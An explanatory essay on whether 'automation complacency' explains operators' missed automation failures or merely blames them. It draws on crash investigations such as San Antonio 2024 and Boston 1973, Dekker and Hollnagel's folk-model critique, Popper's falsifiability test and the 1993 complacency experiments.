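# Is "automation complacency" an explanation or a form of blame?

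## What "automation complacency" means and who objected to it

Automation complacency is the state or behaviour that investigators and researchers attribute to someone who checks an automated system too little and so misses its failure. Aviation specialists first used the term for pilots monitoring an autopilot, and others now apply it to drivers and people who use AI tools. In this literature, the person supervising the system is the operator. A failure that the operator does not detect in time is a miss. For more than twenty years, safety researchers have disagreed about whether the term explains a miss or only gives it a disapproving name.

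One example is a crash in San Antonio, Texas, on the evening of 24 February 2024. A Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at about 75 mph on Interstate 10 under BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. The car ahead changed lanes just in time to avoid a Honda stopped in the lane. Neither BlueCruise nor the Ford's driver braked or swerved, and the Honda's driver was killed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) that the car's infotainment system had distracted the Ford's driver. It also found "overreliance on automation through excess dependence and failure to properly monitor the system". Two weeks later the NTSB (2026) wrote to the federal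 road-safety regulator, asking it to require driver-monitoring systems that minimise "driver disengagement, automation complacency, and misuse of vehicle automation".

The same investigation also found that Ford's monitoring system reset its distraction timer whenever the driver glanced briefly at the road, so a driver could look away repeatedly without setting off the alert. This explains why nothing interrupted the driver, whereas "overreliance" means that the driver depended on the car too much. Critics of the word "complacency" want more findings like the one about the timer, and they suspect that calling the driver overreliant adds little to the bare fact of the crash.

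### Early definitions and Wiener's doubt

In ordinary speech a complacent person is a smug one. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, defines the word as a state in which people are pleased with how they are doing and do not notice danger or trouble. The word usually implies some reproach. *Complacency*, by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes a 2012 conference paper by the safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones, who observed that everyday speakers often use the word to suggest "wilful and ill-advised neglect". The everyday sense concerns how people regard themselves and does not involve machines.

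In the 1970s, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential incident reports from pilots and air traffic controllers, linked complacency to the system being monitored. It defined complacency as self-satisfaction that "may result in non-vigilance based on an unjustified ...". *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, a review of the research (Gawron, 2019), still opens with this definition. In this causal account, the operator feels satisfied, assumes without good grounds that the system is working, and stops watching closely. The wording is a problem because "may" allows the feeling to occur without the lapse, and "unjustified" requires somebody to decide how much trust the system deserved at that moment. The person deciding usually already knows that the system failed.

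Earl Wiener, an American psychologist who studied cockpit automation, questioned the term in the title of his 1981 paper for a Flight Safety Foundation seminar, "Complacency: is the term useful for air safety?" Aerossurance quotes a passage from it in which experience, training and knowledge contribute to complacency, which "makes crews skip hurriedly through checklists", neglect their instruments and take shortcuts. Aerossurance calls this definition paradoxical because it traces accidents to things that ought to prevent them. The definition is also very broad, since every competent crew has experience, training and knowledge, and almost any lapse could be attributed to complacency.

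### A feeling, a way of monitoring and a bad result

Much of the confusion comes from using one word for three things. Sometimes complacency means an attitude, in which the operator is content or trusts the machine too much. David Kaber and Mica Endsley used the word this way in a 1997 paper that Gawron quotes. They defined complacency as "human over-trust in computers" and used a separate term, vigilance decrement, for the failure to notice changes and step in. Sometimes complacency means a way of monitoring, in which the operator checks a source of information less often than the situation requires. SKYbrary reports the view that nobody should call an observer complacent without first showing that the observer looked too rarely. And sometimes the word means the bad result, as in one definition SKYbrary collects from the literature, which equates complacency with lost awareness and "unpreparedness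 to react in timely manner when system fails".

An operator's attitude, how often they check the automation, and whether they miss a failure don't always go together. A contented pilot may keep scanning the instruments out of habit, while a worried one with two other problems to solve may leave the autopilot unchecked for minutes. An operator can miss a faint signal despite checking often, and one who hardly checks will miss nothing if nothing fails. Evidence for one of the three is therefore weak evidence for the others, and some are much easier for investigators to establish. In San Antonio, the NTSB knew the result from the start and had data on the driver's gaze for the last five seconds before impact, but how the driver felt about the car is much harder to determine.

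Psychologists treat concepts such as workload and trust as constructs, which they infer from measurements because they cannot observe them directly. This practice is standard and legitimate, provided that people agree on how to get from the measurements to the concept. An operational definition settles this by defining the concept as whatever a given procedure measures.

Researchers have defined complacency operationally, and one such definition shows both what this approach can achieve and how it can go wrong. In the early 1990s Indramani Singh, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman built a 20-item questionnaire to measure a person's potential for complacency. According to Gawron, one item asks whether people save time by using cash machines instead of bank tellers. The researchers gave the original scale to 139 undergraduates and grouped the items that people tended to answer alike. They labelled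 the groups general automation, confidence, reliance, trust and safety-related complacency. A further 175 students produced similar results.

Lawrence Prinzel and colleagues then used the scale in an experiment for NASA, published in 2001. In two 40-minute sessions, forty students watched an automated system for failures while they managed fuel and kept a marker on target by hand. The experimenters classed everyone above the group's median score as high in complacency, and these students did worse at monitoring.

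Anyone can repeat that procedure, but a median split labels half of any group "high in complacency", however carefully they all watch. The high scorers also did worse at the tracking task, which was manual and so involved no automation to be complacent about. Scores on the scale correlated at about 0.60 with a measure of proneness to boredom and at about 0.71 with a questionnaire on everyday mental slips. Prinzel's team concluded that personality affects who succumbs to automation-induced complacency, but the results are also consistent with the scale partly picking out people whose attention wanders at any task.

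The safety specialist Gareth Lock has pointed out that the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, a scheme for coding the causes of accidents, lists complacency among "adverse mental states" without defining it (Aerossurance repeats the observation). An investigator who chooses that category is using a psychological term without any procedure for deciding when it applies.

### Dekker, Hollnagel and the folk model

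Sidney Dekker, of Griffith University in Brisbane, and Erik Hollnagel, of the University of Southern Denmark, have spent much of their careers criticising how safety specialists explain human error. They call an everyday notion a "folk model" when people use it as if it were a scientific explanation. The phrase recalls "folk psychology", philosophers' term for our ordinary habit of explaining what people do by what they believe and want.

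Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, aimed at the whole field of human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and took automation-induced complacency as their guiding example. Their abstract makes three objections:

- Folk models substitute one label for another, where a scientist would use decomposition, defining the broad term by smaller parts that can each be measured.
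- Folk models are not falsifiable, which means that no possible observation would show them to be wrong.
- People easily stretch folk models to situations that the models were never meant to cover.

They proposed paying less attention to "inferred and uncertain states of the mind" and more to the characteristics of human performance. For complacency, this would mean studying how people monitor automation instead of whether they feel complacent.

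That abstract does not accuse anyone of blaming operators. Dekker had made that charge most plainly two years earlier in *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* (2002), a handbook for accident investigators, where he called labels such as complacency "judgments in disguise". He argued that an investigator who writes "complacency" is still writing "human error", and is tracing the trouble to somebody who lacked the motivation to look closely. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki had already made this objection in 2000. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, they wrote that to describe behaviour as complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in poor design.

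The charge that "complacency" is scientifically empty and the charge that it blames people need separate evidence. The two texts are easy to conflate because the *Field Guide* also contains a "rough guide" to folk models, with the same three marks that the 2004 paper lists. But a term can be scientifically empty without blaming anyone, and negligence, which has a fairly exact legal test, still blames people. A good operational definition of complacency could therefore answer the objection in the 2004 abstract without answering the charge of blame.

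The term can also be used to criticize an employer. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the operator was looking at a phone. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause. It mentioned complacency in a separate criticism of Uber, which it said lacked "adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency". Here the term describes a foreseeable hazard that the employer should have managed. It carries much less blame for the individual than Dekker's account would suggest, though it is no better defined.

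### The word in current use and the order of the debate

People in the industry have read the critique. SKYbrary prints the three marks of a folk model, almost word for word from the *Field Guide*, directly beneath its own definition of complacency. But the term is still in use. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025), a review meant for people who automate office work, describes automation complacency as a situation in which humans become "too comfortable and complacent with an automation technology". This definition is circular. The review then uses a related term, automation bias, for the failure to monitor, although non-vigilance was the core of the lapse in NASA's definition of complacency.

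Writers on AI also use the term. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists complacency, automation bias, acquiescence, anchoring and, as a separate item, overreliance among the effects that good oversight of AI agents should prevent. Complacency and overreliance are hard to distinguish, since the NTSB faulted the San Antonio driver for complacency and then asked the regulator for protection against overreliance. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) cites research on complacency to support a narrower point, that a person's recorded acceptance of an AI system's output does not establish that the output is correct. That point doesn't depend on whether or how complacency is defined, since it requires only that people sometimes accept wrong output.

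Wiener had questioned the word in 1981, and Moray and Inagaki in 2000. Dekker's *Field Guide* followed in 2002 and his joint paper with Hollnagel in 2004. Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008, and in 2010 Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey published the review of complacency and automation bias on which Vu and colleagues still rely. Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled earlier experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis of how the degree of automation affects human performance. In 2015 Wickens and colleagues published a study on using a model to predict complacency, and Dekker published a paper on situation awareness, an operator's perception and understanding of what is happening and what will happen next. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) wrote about the field as a whole again in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, this time about its habit of treating human variability as a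 liability.

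## Does the word explain a missed failure or rename it?

Dekker and Hollnagel first object, in *Human factors and folk models*, that complacency is usually defined with another psychological term that is just as broad. The works they cite include books for pilots, such as Campbell and Bagshaw's *Human performance and limitations in aviation* and Kern's *Flight Discipline*. SKYbrary prints a sample of the definitions that critics object to. Authors have equated complacency with overconfidence, self-satisfaction, a "low index of suspicion", a "state of confidence plus contentment" and a "trait that can lead to a reduced awareness of danger". According to Aerossurance, Innes-Jones also found that researchers define it in terms of boredom, trust, workload and attention.

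These definitions describe different things. A trait lasts for years, while a state may pass in minutes. An investigator would look for different evidence of boredom than of contentment. The definitions also don't explain how the lapse happens. According to SKYbrary, looking for self-satisfaction in an air traffic controller's behaviour is no more convincing than looking for complacency, because nobody has described what causes self-satisfaction or how it then reduces vigilance. An explanation of the lapse would have to include both steps.

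For monitoring, a decomposition might specify which displays the operator looked at, how long the gaps between looks were, and whether the failure was visible during any of them. Investigators can settle each point from a good recording without judging the operator's mood. Dekker and Hollnagel add that measurement depends on a model of the task that identifies which parts of the performance are essential. Counting a pilot's glances at the altimeter is informative only if someone has worked out why the pilot needs to know the altitude at that point in the flight.

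The objection doesn't apply to every definition that refers to another construct, because some constructs can be measured. Psychologists can measure overconfidence, for example, by asking people how sure they are and comparing the answers with how often they are right. Innes-Jones recommends replacing "complacency" with the perception and tolerance of risk. Her terms do more than rename complacency, because they separate a person who did not see a risk from one who saw it and accepted it, and an interviewer could often tell them apart. The objection is fair when a term is defined only through other terms, none of them tied to anything observable, and every definition in SKYbrary's sample refers to another construct and stops there.

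### The circle and the two missing links

Loose definitions of complacency make it easy to argue in a circle. Suppose an autopilot changes mode and the pilot doesn't notice. An investigator explains the miss by saying the pilot was complacent. When a colleague asks how the investigator knows that, the investigator points to the missed mode change. The only evidence of complacency is the event it was supposed to explain, so the colleague has learned nothing new.

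In *The danger of losing situation awareness*, Dekker (2015) attributes a version of this circular argument with two labels to John Flach, another human factors researcher. In it, complacency explains why an operator lost situation awareness, and that loss is the evidence of complacency. The second label makes the circularity harder to spot but adds no evidence.

Dekker also writes that Moray and Inagaki have shown complacency to be "nonsense", but circular reasoning alone does not establish that. Doctors infer an infection from a fever and then explain the fever by the infection. This is reasonable because infections have other signs, which a doctor can look for and may not find. The reasoning would be empty only if the fever were the only evidence. Complacency could likewise explain a missed failure if investigators had separate evidence of it. In the NASA experiment with forty students,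 the questionnaire scores did not depend on how many failures the students missed, so the explanation was not circular, whatever its other weaknesses. After an accident, a record of where the operator had been looking before the failure could also provide separate evidence.

In *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations*, Dekker asks investigators who use a label like "complacency" to state which actions in the evidence amounted to complacency, according to some accepted model of it, and to show how those actions contributed to the accident.

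To show that the driver in the San Antonio crash was complacent, an investigator would need a record of the driver's gaze and a standard for how often a driver using BlueCruise needs to look at the road. To show that complacency caused the crash, the investigator would also need a calculation that a driver who met this standard could have avoided the stationary Honda, given that the car ahead had only just moved out of the way. Each claim needs its own evidence because a driver may look away for far too long and still hit something that no attentive driver could have avoided.

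Dekker concludes that investigators who have identified the actions and traced their effects no longer need the label. This is mostly right for a single accident, but less clearly right for research on many accidents, where people need a name for the cases they group together.

Investigators can also fail to make these connections even when they appear to have plenty of evidence. In *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, Dekker (2002) discusses the official report on an airliner that flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, which attributed the crew's errors partly to "hurry". The flight was almost two hours late, and the captain had asked the first officer to keep the speed up in the descent. About ten minutes later, the pilots took four seconds to accept a straight-in approach to a different runway, and the first officer said they would "have to scramble to get down".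 Dekker objects that the investigators picked such fragments from more than half an hour of flight because they already had "hurry" in mind, and he calls the result a set of tautologies.

That is too strong, because the first officer's remark is direct evidence of haste at that moment, and would be even if the aircraft had landed safely. But Dekker is right that a few remarks made minutes apart cannot establish that a single condition lasted throughout and caused the errors in between. Someone looking for signs of complacency would have the same problem and weaker evidence, since pilots seldom say that they have stopped checking.

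### The Boston crash of 1973

In the *Field Guide*, Dekker uses the example of an accident that investigators explained before the label "automation-induced complacency" was available. On 31 July 1973, Delta Air Lines Flight 723, a DC-9, struck a seawall in fog short of the runway at Boston's Logan airport. All 89 people aboard died, one of them more than four months later. The NTSB reconstructed the approach from the flight recorders, the wreckage and simulator tests in its *Aircraft Accident Report, Delta Air Lines, Inc., Douglas DC-9-31, N975NE, Boston, Massachusetts* (1974).

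The controller, who was busy keeping two other aircraft apart, turned the flight towards the runway's radio beam at 45 degrees, when the rules allowed at most 30. He did not clear it for the approach until the crew asked. The crew continued the approach even though the plane was too high and too fast. It passed the outer marker, a radio beacon about five nautical miles from the runway, at about 206 knots, 46 knots above the airline's recommended maximum. It was also more than 200 feet above the glide slope, the radio beam that marks the correct path of descent.

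The first officer was using a flight director, an instrument that displays steering commands as two bars for the pilot to follow. In its usual mode, it gave no descent guidance to an aircraft that had joined the runway beam from above the glide slope. The NTSB believed that the crew tried to switch to approach mode to get this guidance and selected go-around mode by mistake. Go-around mode is meant for abandoning a landing, so the bars show the pilot how to keep the wings level but not how to steer towards the runway's centreline.

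Both pilots had used a different make of flight director, on which turning the selector fully clockwise gave approach mode. On the new one, the same position gave go-around mode. Investigators found the selector in that position in the wreckage. When simulator pilots followed the steering bar in go-around mode, they drifted far from the centreline.

The Boston crew noticed that something was wrong. A minute before impact, the pilots remarked that the command bar was not showing much. Twenty-five seconds before impact, the captain told the first officer to use the basic position display instead, adding "I don't trust that thing". He then called the control tower, and the controller reported visibility of more than 6,000 feet on the runway but also mentioned a heavy fog bank at the approach end. During this exchange the aircraft descended through 216 feet, the decision height, at which pilots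 must climb away if they cannot see the runway. The captain had made none of the altitude call-outs that the landing checklist required.

The NTSB concluded that a series of discrepancies, none of them critical, had added up to a high-risk situation. It listed the irregular turn and excessive speed, the late clearance, the first officer's preoccupation with the flight director, and the captain's divided attention. Dekker thinks investigators today would "most likely" cite complacency by the first officer and a loss of situation awareness by the whole crew. The table compares what a reader could check in each account.

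| Question | The NTSB's account | A verdict of "complacency" |
|---|---|---|
| What held the pilots' attention? | The flight director, according to their recorded remarks | No answer |
| What did they fail to do? | Make the altitude call-outs, which are missing from the voice recording | Monitor properly, with the crash as the evidence |
| Why did the steering commands mislead them? | The selector was in the go-around position, and simulator pilots drifted off course in that mode | No answer |
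| Why did they have so little time? | The clearance came late, and the aircraft was 46 knots too fast at the outer marker | No answer |

The detail also gave people a reason to examine the aircraft's logbook, which a verdict of complacency would not have done. The logbook listed 49 faults in the radio and flight instruments in just over three months, after a programme that had replaced the original instruments with Delta's standard ones. Within a month of the crash, the NTSB asked the Federal Aviation Administration to investigate that programme and to review how well Delta detected and corrected the faults. It also asked the agency to consider restricting the modified aircraft until the cause was known.

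Dekker's comparison makes the old report look somewhat better than it is. The NTSB's statement of probable cause opens with "the failure of the flightcrew to monitor altitude", which is the kind of finding he criticises elsewhere. He paraphrases with approval the sentence about accumulating discrepancies, but it includes the condition "without positive flight management", a phrase as broad as "complacency". "Preoccupation" is also an inference about the first officer's mind. The investigators based it on his remarks and on what the crew left undone, since nobody had recorded where he was looking.

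Dekker is also guessing what a modern investigator would write, and the label "complacency" would fit this crash badly. The first officer was paying the flight director too much attention rather than checking it too little, and the captain openly distrusted it. A careful investigator could reject the label for those reasons. If Dekker is right that many would use it anyway, the same word would cover both a driver who stops supervising the automation and a pilot who is absorbed in it.

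### Molière's opium and one-word explanations

In a comedy by Molière, a would-be doctor explains that opium makes people sleepy because it has a dormitive virtue, a power to cause sleep. Molière was mocking scholars who explained what things do by their inner natures. Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, applied the joke to his own field in *Surrogates for Theory*, a 2009 essay for the Association for Psychological Science.

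Gigerenzer distinguishes a circular restatement from a one-word explanation. A circular restatement repeats the observation in slightly different words, as in the opium example. A one-word explanation refers to something other than the observation, but the researcher never specifies how that thing works.

"Complacency" can explain a missed failure or rename it, depending on what the writer means by the word. If it means being unprepared to react when the system fails, as in one of SKYbrary's definitions, attributing a miss to complacency only restates the miss. But a writer who means contentment or excessive trust is referring to something distinct from the miss. The comparison with opium is therefore unfair to that writer, though they still need to explain how contentment or trust leads to a miss.

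A one-word explanation is weak because its meaning can shift to suit the result. Gigerenzer (2010), in *Personal Reflections on Theory and Psychology*, gives the example of "representativeness". People expect black after a run of reds at roulette, and psychologists said this was because a black would make the sequence more representative of chance. People also expect another basket after a basketball player scores several times in a row. Psychologists attributed that to representativeness too, this time because people take even a short run to be representative of the process behind it. Gigerenzer argues that no formal model of similarity could predict both expectations.

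Measuring the parts of a concept separately can show that researchers have been using one word for different things. Psychologists have used "availability" sometimes for the number of examples that come to mind and sometimes for the ease with which they come. According to Gigerenzer's 2009 essay, researchers who measured both found that they differed, and that neither correlated with the judgments of frequency that availability was supposed to explain. Researchers might find something similar with complacency if they measured how contented operators were, how often they checked the system and how many failures they missed, all in the same people.

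Gigerenzer's own work replaces a label with a rule that makes numerical predictions. *Can psychology learn from the natural sciences?* (Gigerenzer, 2024) describes how people decide which of two cities is larger. If they have heard of only one, they choose that one. If this rule picks the larger city 80% of the time, and a person knows nothing useful about the cities beyond their names, that person should get half the answers right when they recognise all the cities or none, but up to 64% when they recognise some. Nobody could derive those figures from the statement that some cities are more "salient" than others.

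Gigerenzer objects to words that make researchers seem to have an explanation when they don't, but not to researchers who admit they lack one. The Boston investigators wrote that they could not determine why the captain had not taken firmer control, although the deviations he faced were large enough to justify abandoning the approach. If they had attributed his inaction to "complacency", readers would not have known that an explanation was missing.

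### What a name can still tell an investigator

Some defenders of human factors research consider the matter closed. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) asserts that Parasuraman, Wickens and Sheridan "thoroughly debunked" the 2004 critique. But it says this while defending situation awareness, and their 2008 reply argued that situation awareness, workload and trust are sound constructs. The reply did not include complacency, the critics' guiding example, in that list. Complacency therefore needs its own defence, and a reasonable one can start with the opium example.

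Even "dormitive virtue" carries some information. It attributes the patient's sleep to the opium rather than the late hour or a warm room, and a doctor could test that by giving opium at noon in a cold room. Similarly, "complacency" attributes a miss to the operator. An investigator who uses the word seriously denies that the display was blank, the signal was too faint to detect or the failure left no time to react. Dekker grants part of this in the *Field Guide*, writing that labels such as complacency are in one sense better than "human error" because they "provide some specification" of what happened.

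This defence concedes a good deal, because knowing where a cause lies is different from knowing how it works, and "human error" already placed the cause in the operator. The investigator also has to rule out a blank display, a faint signal and a lack of time before using the word, and a reader learns more from those checks than from the label. Sometimes the cause lies in both the operator and the machine. In San Antonio, both the driver and Ford's distraction timer played a part. At Boston, a habit that had worked with the old selector probably produced the wrong mode on the new one.

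The other defence is that people often name a pattern before they understand it. Ships' doctors could recognise scurvy and treat it with citrus fruit long before anyone knew about vitamin C. Complacency may be at a similar stage. Innes-Jones concluded from earlier research that complacency effects are most likely when operators see the automation as highly reliable, and that they get worse when operators are busy. If so, an investigator can learn something about the risk of a miss from the system's record and the operator's workload, even without knowing how these conditions lead to a miss. An employer could use the same information to decide which jobs need extra safeguards.

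Used in this way, though, "complacency" is the name of an effect, so it cannot also be the cause. An investigator can still use the word to note that a miss resembles others that happened under similar conditions. But anyone who defends it as a provisional name for the pattern has accepted that the pattern is still unexplained.

Even when people call themselves complacent, the details they add may explain more than the word does. Aerossurance quotes a British investigation of a May 2015 incident in which a train nearly hit track workers near Doncaster. No automation was involved, and the whole team agreed that complacency was a factor. They had walked back from the site safely earlier that day with trains still running, and they assumed they could do the same after lunch. The uneventful first walk explains why they took the risk again, and calling them complacent adds nothing to that explanation.

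## Could any observation show that complacency was absent?

An investigator who infers complacency from a miss, and then explains the miss by complacency, can never be proved wrong. Every miss seems to confirm the explanation, and nobody asks for an explanation when the operator catches the failure. Dekker and Hollnagel raised this as a separate objection in *Human factors and folk models*. They called folk models immune to falsification, and they considered falsification "the most important scientific quality check". They cite *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* by Karl Popper, who made falsification the mark of science.

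Other researchers tend to merge this objection with the charge of circularity. In the editorial *Situation awareness*, which introduced a journal debate, Carsten and Vanderhaegen (2015) summarised Dekker and Hollnagel as saying that such concepts were "often circular in terms of cause and effect". The objections overlap, since nothing can refute a circular explanation. But people can also protect a claim that isn't circular from refutation, for instance by changing what it means whenever the evidence goes against it. Measuring complacency separately from the miss would remove the circularity, but people could still protect the claim in this way.

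### Popper's test

Popper started from the fact that no number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, but a single black swan can disprove it. He concluded that a theory is scientific only if it rules out something that people could look for and might find.

Karl Popper often compared Einstein's general relativity with Alfred Adler's psychology. Einstein's theory predicted how far the sun's gravity would bend starlight, and the astronomers who photographed the eclipse of 1919 could have found that the prediction was wrong. Adler's theory explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who dies trying to save the child. An Adlerian could say that both men felt inferior, and that one needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. Because the theory could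 explain either man's behaviour, neither could count as evidence against it.

"Complacency" can be abused in the same way. If the word can cover both the first officer at Boston, who was absorbed in his flight director, and a driver who hardly supervises the car, then no record of where a person looked can show that the person was not complacent.

Popper also saw that people can rescue almost any theory if they are determined enough. Someone who insists that all swans are white can say that black ones are not swans. A fair test therefore depends partly on a theory's supporters, who have to say in advance what would make them give it up. Popper valued theories whose predictions could easily have proved wrong. A forecast that it will rain somewhere in Scotland this year could be wrong, but people would learn little if it came true.

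### A word, a claim and a verdict

The word "complacency" does not assert anything by itself. Nobody can refute it, any more than they can refute "temperature" or "Tuesday".

A general claim about complacency, such as "complacent operators miss more failures than other operators do", could be false, provided that the writer can tell who is complacent without counting misses.

A verdict on an accident, such as "the crew of Flight 723 was complacent", is a statement about particular people at a particular time. It can be false, but many such verdicts are hard to check. Popper pointed out that nobody can refute the bare statement that white ravens exist, because nobody can search the whole universe, but anyone can look to see whether there is one in this room. A verdict of complacency that specifies no times or actions is hard to refute in a similar way. The claim that "neither pilot looked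 at the altimeter in the last thirty seconds" is testable, because a reader knows what evidence would show it to be wrong.

Dekker and Hollnagel object to "folk models", a phrase that could cover the word "complacency", the verdict that a particular person was complacent, and the general claim about complacency. Their objection is irrelevant to the word but often fair when applied to the verdict. Whether it applies to the general claim depends on how a researcher decides who is complacent.

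### An invented example with 100 operators

In a later edition of the *Field Guide*, quoted in Minot Skeptical Society's *folk models* (2010), Dekker says folk models are hard to prove wrong because they aren't broken down into components. If he is right, a definition with an observable component should solve the problem, and some made-up numbers show to what extent it does.

Suppose 100 operators each supervise the same automated system, which fails once, and 30 of them miss the failure. One researcher counts those 30 as complacent because they missed it. Another researcher measured each operator's looking rate, which is how often an operator checks a given source of information, and set a cut-off before the failure. She counts the operators below the cut-off as complacent.

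| How the researcher defines complacency | Group | Operators | Missed the failure | Share who missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the miss | Complacent | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| By the miss | Not complacent | 70 | 0 | 0% |
| By looking rate | Complacent (looked rarely) | 38 | 18 | 47% |
| By looking rate | Not complacent (looked often) | 62 | 12 | 19% |

If complacency is defined as missing the failure, it correlates perfectly with missed failures. That would be true whether 3 operators had missed the failure or 97, so the correlation can't explain why any of them missed it.

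Defining complacency by looking rate gives a much weaker relationship, but one that could have turned out differently. If how often people looked made no difference, about 30% of each group should have missed the failure, or roughly 11 of the 38 and 19 of the 62. A gap as wide as the one in the table would then appear by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such studies. The researcher could also have found that people who looked rarely did better, perhaps because they looked at the right moments.

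Under this definition, an observation can show that complacency was absent. The researcher observed that 62 people were not complacent, and 12 of them still missed the failure. Another 20 people were complacent but caught it. If complacency were instead defined by missing the failure, the 12 would count as complacent and the 20 would not.

The example also shows that a claim can be falsifiable but uninformative. People who seldom look at a display are obviously more likely to miss something on it, so a researcher who predicts this is unlikely to be wrong. The more interesting claims are about why people seldom look, which might be because of contentment, long experience of a machine that works, or two other jobs that need doing at once. The table has no data on any of these causes, and the 38 may have been the busiest operators.

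The cut-off needs a justification too. A researcher who could move it after seeing who missed the failure could probably find a position that produced a convincing gap. Fixing the cut-off beforehand prevents this but doesn't make it the right one. Moray and Inagaki argued that calling an operator complacent requires a benchmark for how often a good monitor would look.

### The experiments of 1993

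Psychologists had tested claims of this kind more than ten years before Dekker and Hollnagel said the notion could not be tested. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported two experiments that they described as the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. Dekker and Hollnagel list the paper in their references.

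Forty people worked through four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They kept a marker on target by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The operators were supposed to notice any malfunctions the routine missed. The experimenters defined the routine's reliability as the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant for some operators, either low or high, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

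After about 20 minutes, operators whose automation had constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than operators whose automation varied in reliability. When the researchers gave people no task other than monitoring, they detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability was constant or variable.

Several hypotheses were at risk in these experiments, and some of them failed.

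| Hypothesis | Result that would count against it | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Operators who are busy with other tasks detect fewer failures when reliability is constant than when it varies | Equal or better detection with constant reliability | Substantially worse detection with constant reliability |
| Constant reliability harms detection even when the operator has nothing else to do | Equal detection when monitoring is the only task | Equal detection, so the hypothesis failed |
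| Operators missed failures because the display made them too hard to see | Efficient detection when monitoring is the only task | Very efficient detection, so the hypothesis failed |
| Monitoring is so dull that people do it badly without other work to keep them alert | Efficient detection when monitoring is the only task | Very efficient detection, so the hypothesis failed, at least for sessions of this length |

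The failure of the boredom hypothesis matters because some researchers define complacency in terms of boredom. People with nothing to do but watch should have been the most bored, yet they did well, and the misses came from people who were busy.

A popular theory of complacency holds that people stop checking a machine because it is nearly always right. That theory predicts a gap between operators with highly reliable automation and operators with unreliable automation. The researchers emphasised a different gap, between operators whose automation had constant reliability and those whose automation had changing reliability. The constant group included people whose automation was consistently poor. This result fits an account in which operators learn what to expect from a machine and then stop updating their view of it. It less directly supports the idea that they trust it too much.

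In these experiments, then, some observations could have counted against claims about complacency. It is less clear that the experiments measured complacency, because the researchers scored detection. They wrote that the lower detection rate indicated that constant reliability had "induced 'complacency'", and they put the word in quotation marks in the title too. Detection scores don't show whether an operator stopped looking at the system display or looked but failed to take in what it showed. They also don't show whether the operator was contented.

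*Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, a technical report by Parasuraman, Bahri, Molloy and Singh, warns that over-reliance on automated systems may lead to complacency in pilots. The researchers therefore treated complacency as distinct from reliance. Testing whether one leads to the other would require a separate measure of each, so a count of missed failures cannot serve as both.

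In 2009 one member of the team co-wrote *Effects of Automation Reliability and Training on Automation Induced Complacency* (Singh, Tiwari and Singh, 2009), which defines complacency as "inability to detect an automation malfunction". The researchers had 120 non-pilots operate a flight simulation and studied how training, reliability and workload affected complacency in this sense. Their hypotheses were falsifiable, because training might have made no difference to the number of malfunctions that people caught. But complacency in this sense cannot explain why the participants missed malfunctions, because it is only another name for missing them.

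An experimenter could remove the word "complacency" from both studies without losing any data. The 1993 result would then be that people with several tasks detect fewer automation failures when the automation's reliability does not change. That claim is falsifiable and useful, and it contains no folk model. It also leaves open why the effect occurs, which "complacency" had seemed to explain.

### The reply of 2008

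In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to Dekker and Hollnagel and to an earlier paper by Dekker and David Woods. They argued that the critics had applied the test of falsifiability to constructs when it should be applied to hypotheses. De Winter (2014), in *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX*, a paper about this dispute, quotes the central passage, in which they write that a construct such as workload "is not a statement of fact", so "falsifiability of the construct itself is a meaningless notion". Researchers can test hypotheses that contain the construct, such as a prediction that pilots with a higher workload will make more errors. If the prediction fails, they learn something about workload and errors, and they can still use the concept of workload in other hypotheses.

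This is logically correct, and Popper would have agreed, since he applied his falsifiability test to theories and not to the terms in them. It answers the part of the objection that is about the word "complacency".

This defence is incomplete, however, because scientists do abandon constructs. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning as the release of a substance, phlogiston. But metals get heavier when they burn, which is hard to explain if they are losing something, and some defenders resorted to suggesting that phlogiston had negative weight. Nobody refuted the term itself, but chemists gave up the concept when the hypotheses that used it had stopped working. A construct that no result could discredit in this way would deserve suspicion, even if "unfalsifiable" is the wrong word for it.

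Research on workload shows what such a result might look like. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* discusses the finding that people's ratings of their own workload do not agree well with physiological measures or with performance, which raises doubts about whether a single thing called workload lies behind all three. The paper concludes that poor measures may be part of the explanation but not all of it. Observations can therefore count against a construct by giving researchers a reason to split it up or drop it.

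In their 2008 reply, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also maintained that researchers can measure these constructs through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports, with computational models as a supplement, and that the constructs are "distinct from human performance". That distinction is essential because it means the constructs can explain performance without circular reasoning.

Complacency, which was not among the constructs they set out to defend, does not always meet that condition. A year later, Singh, Tiwari and Singh adopted a definition that makes complacency a kind of performance, and under that definition it cannot meet the condition.

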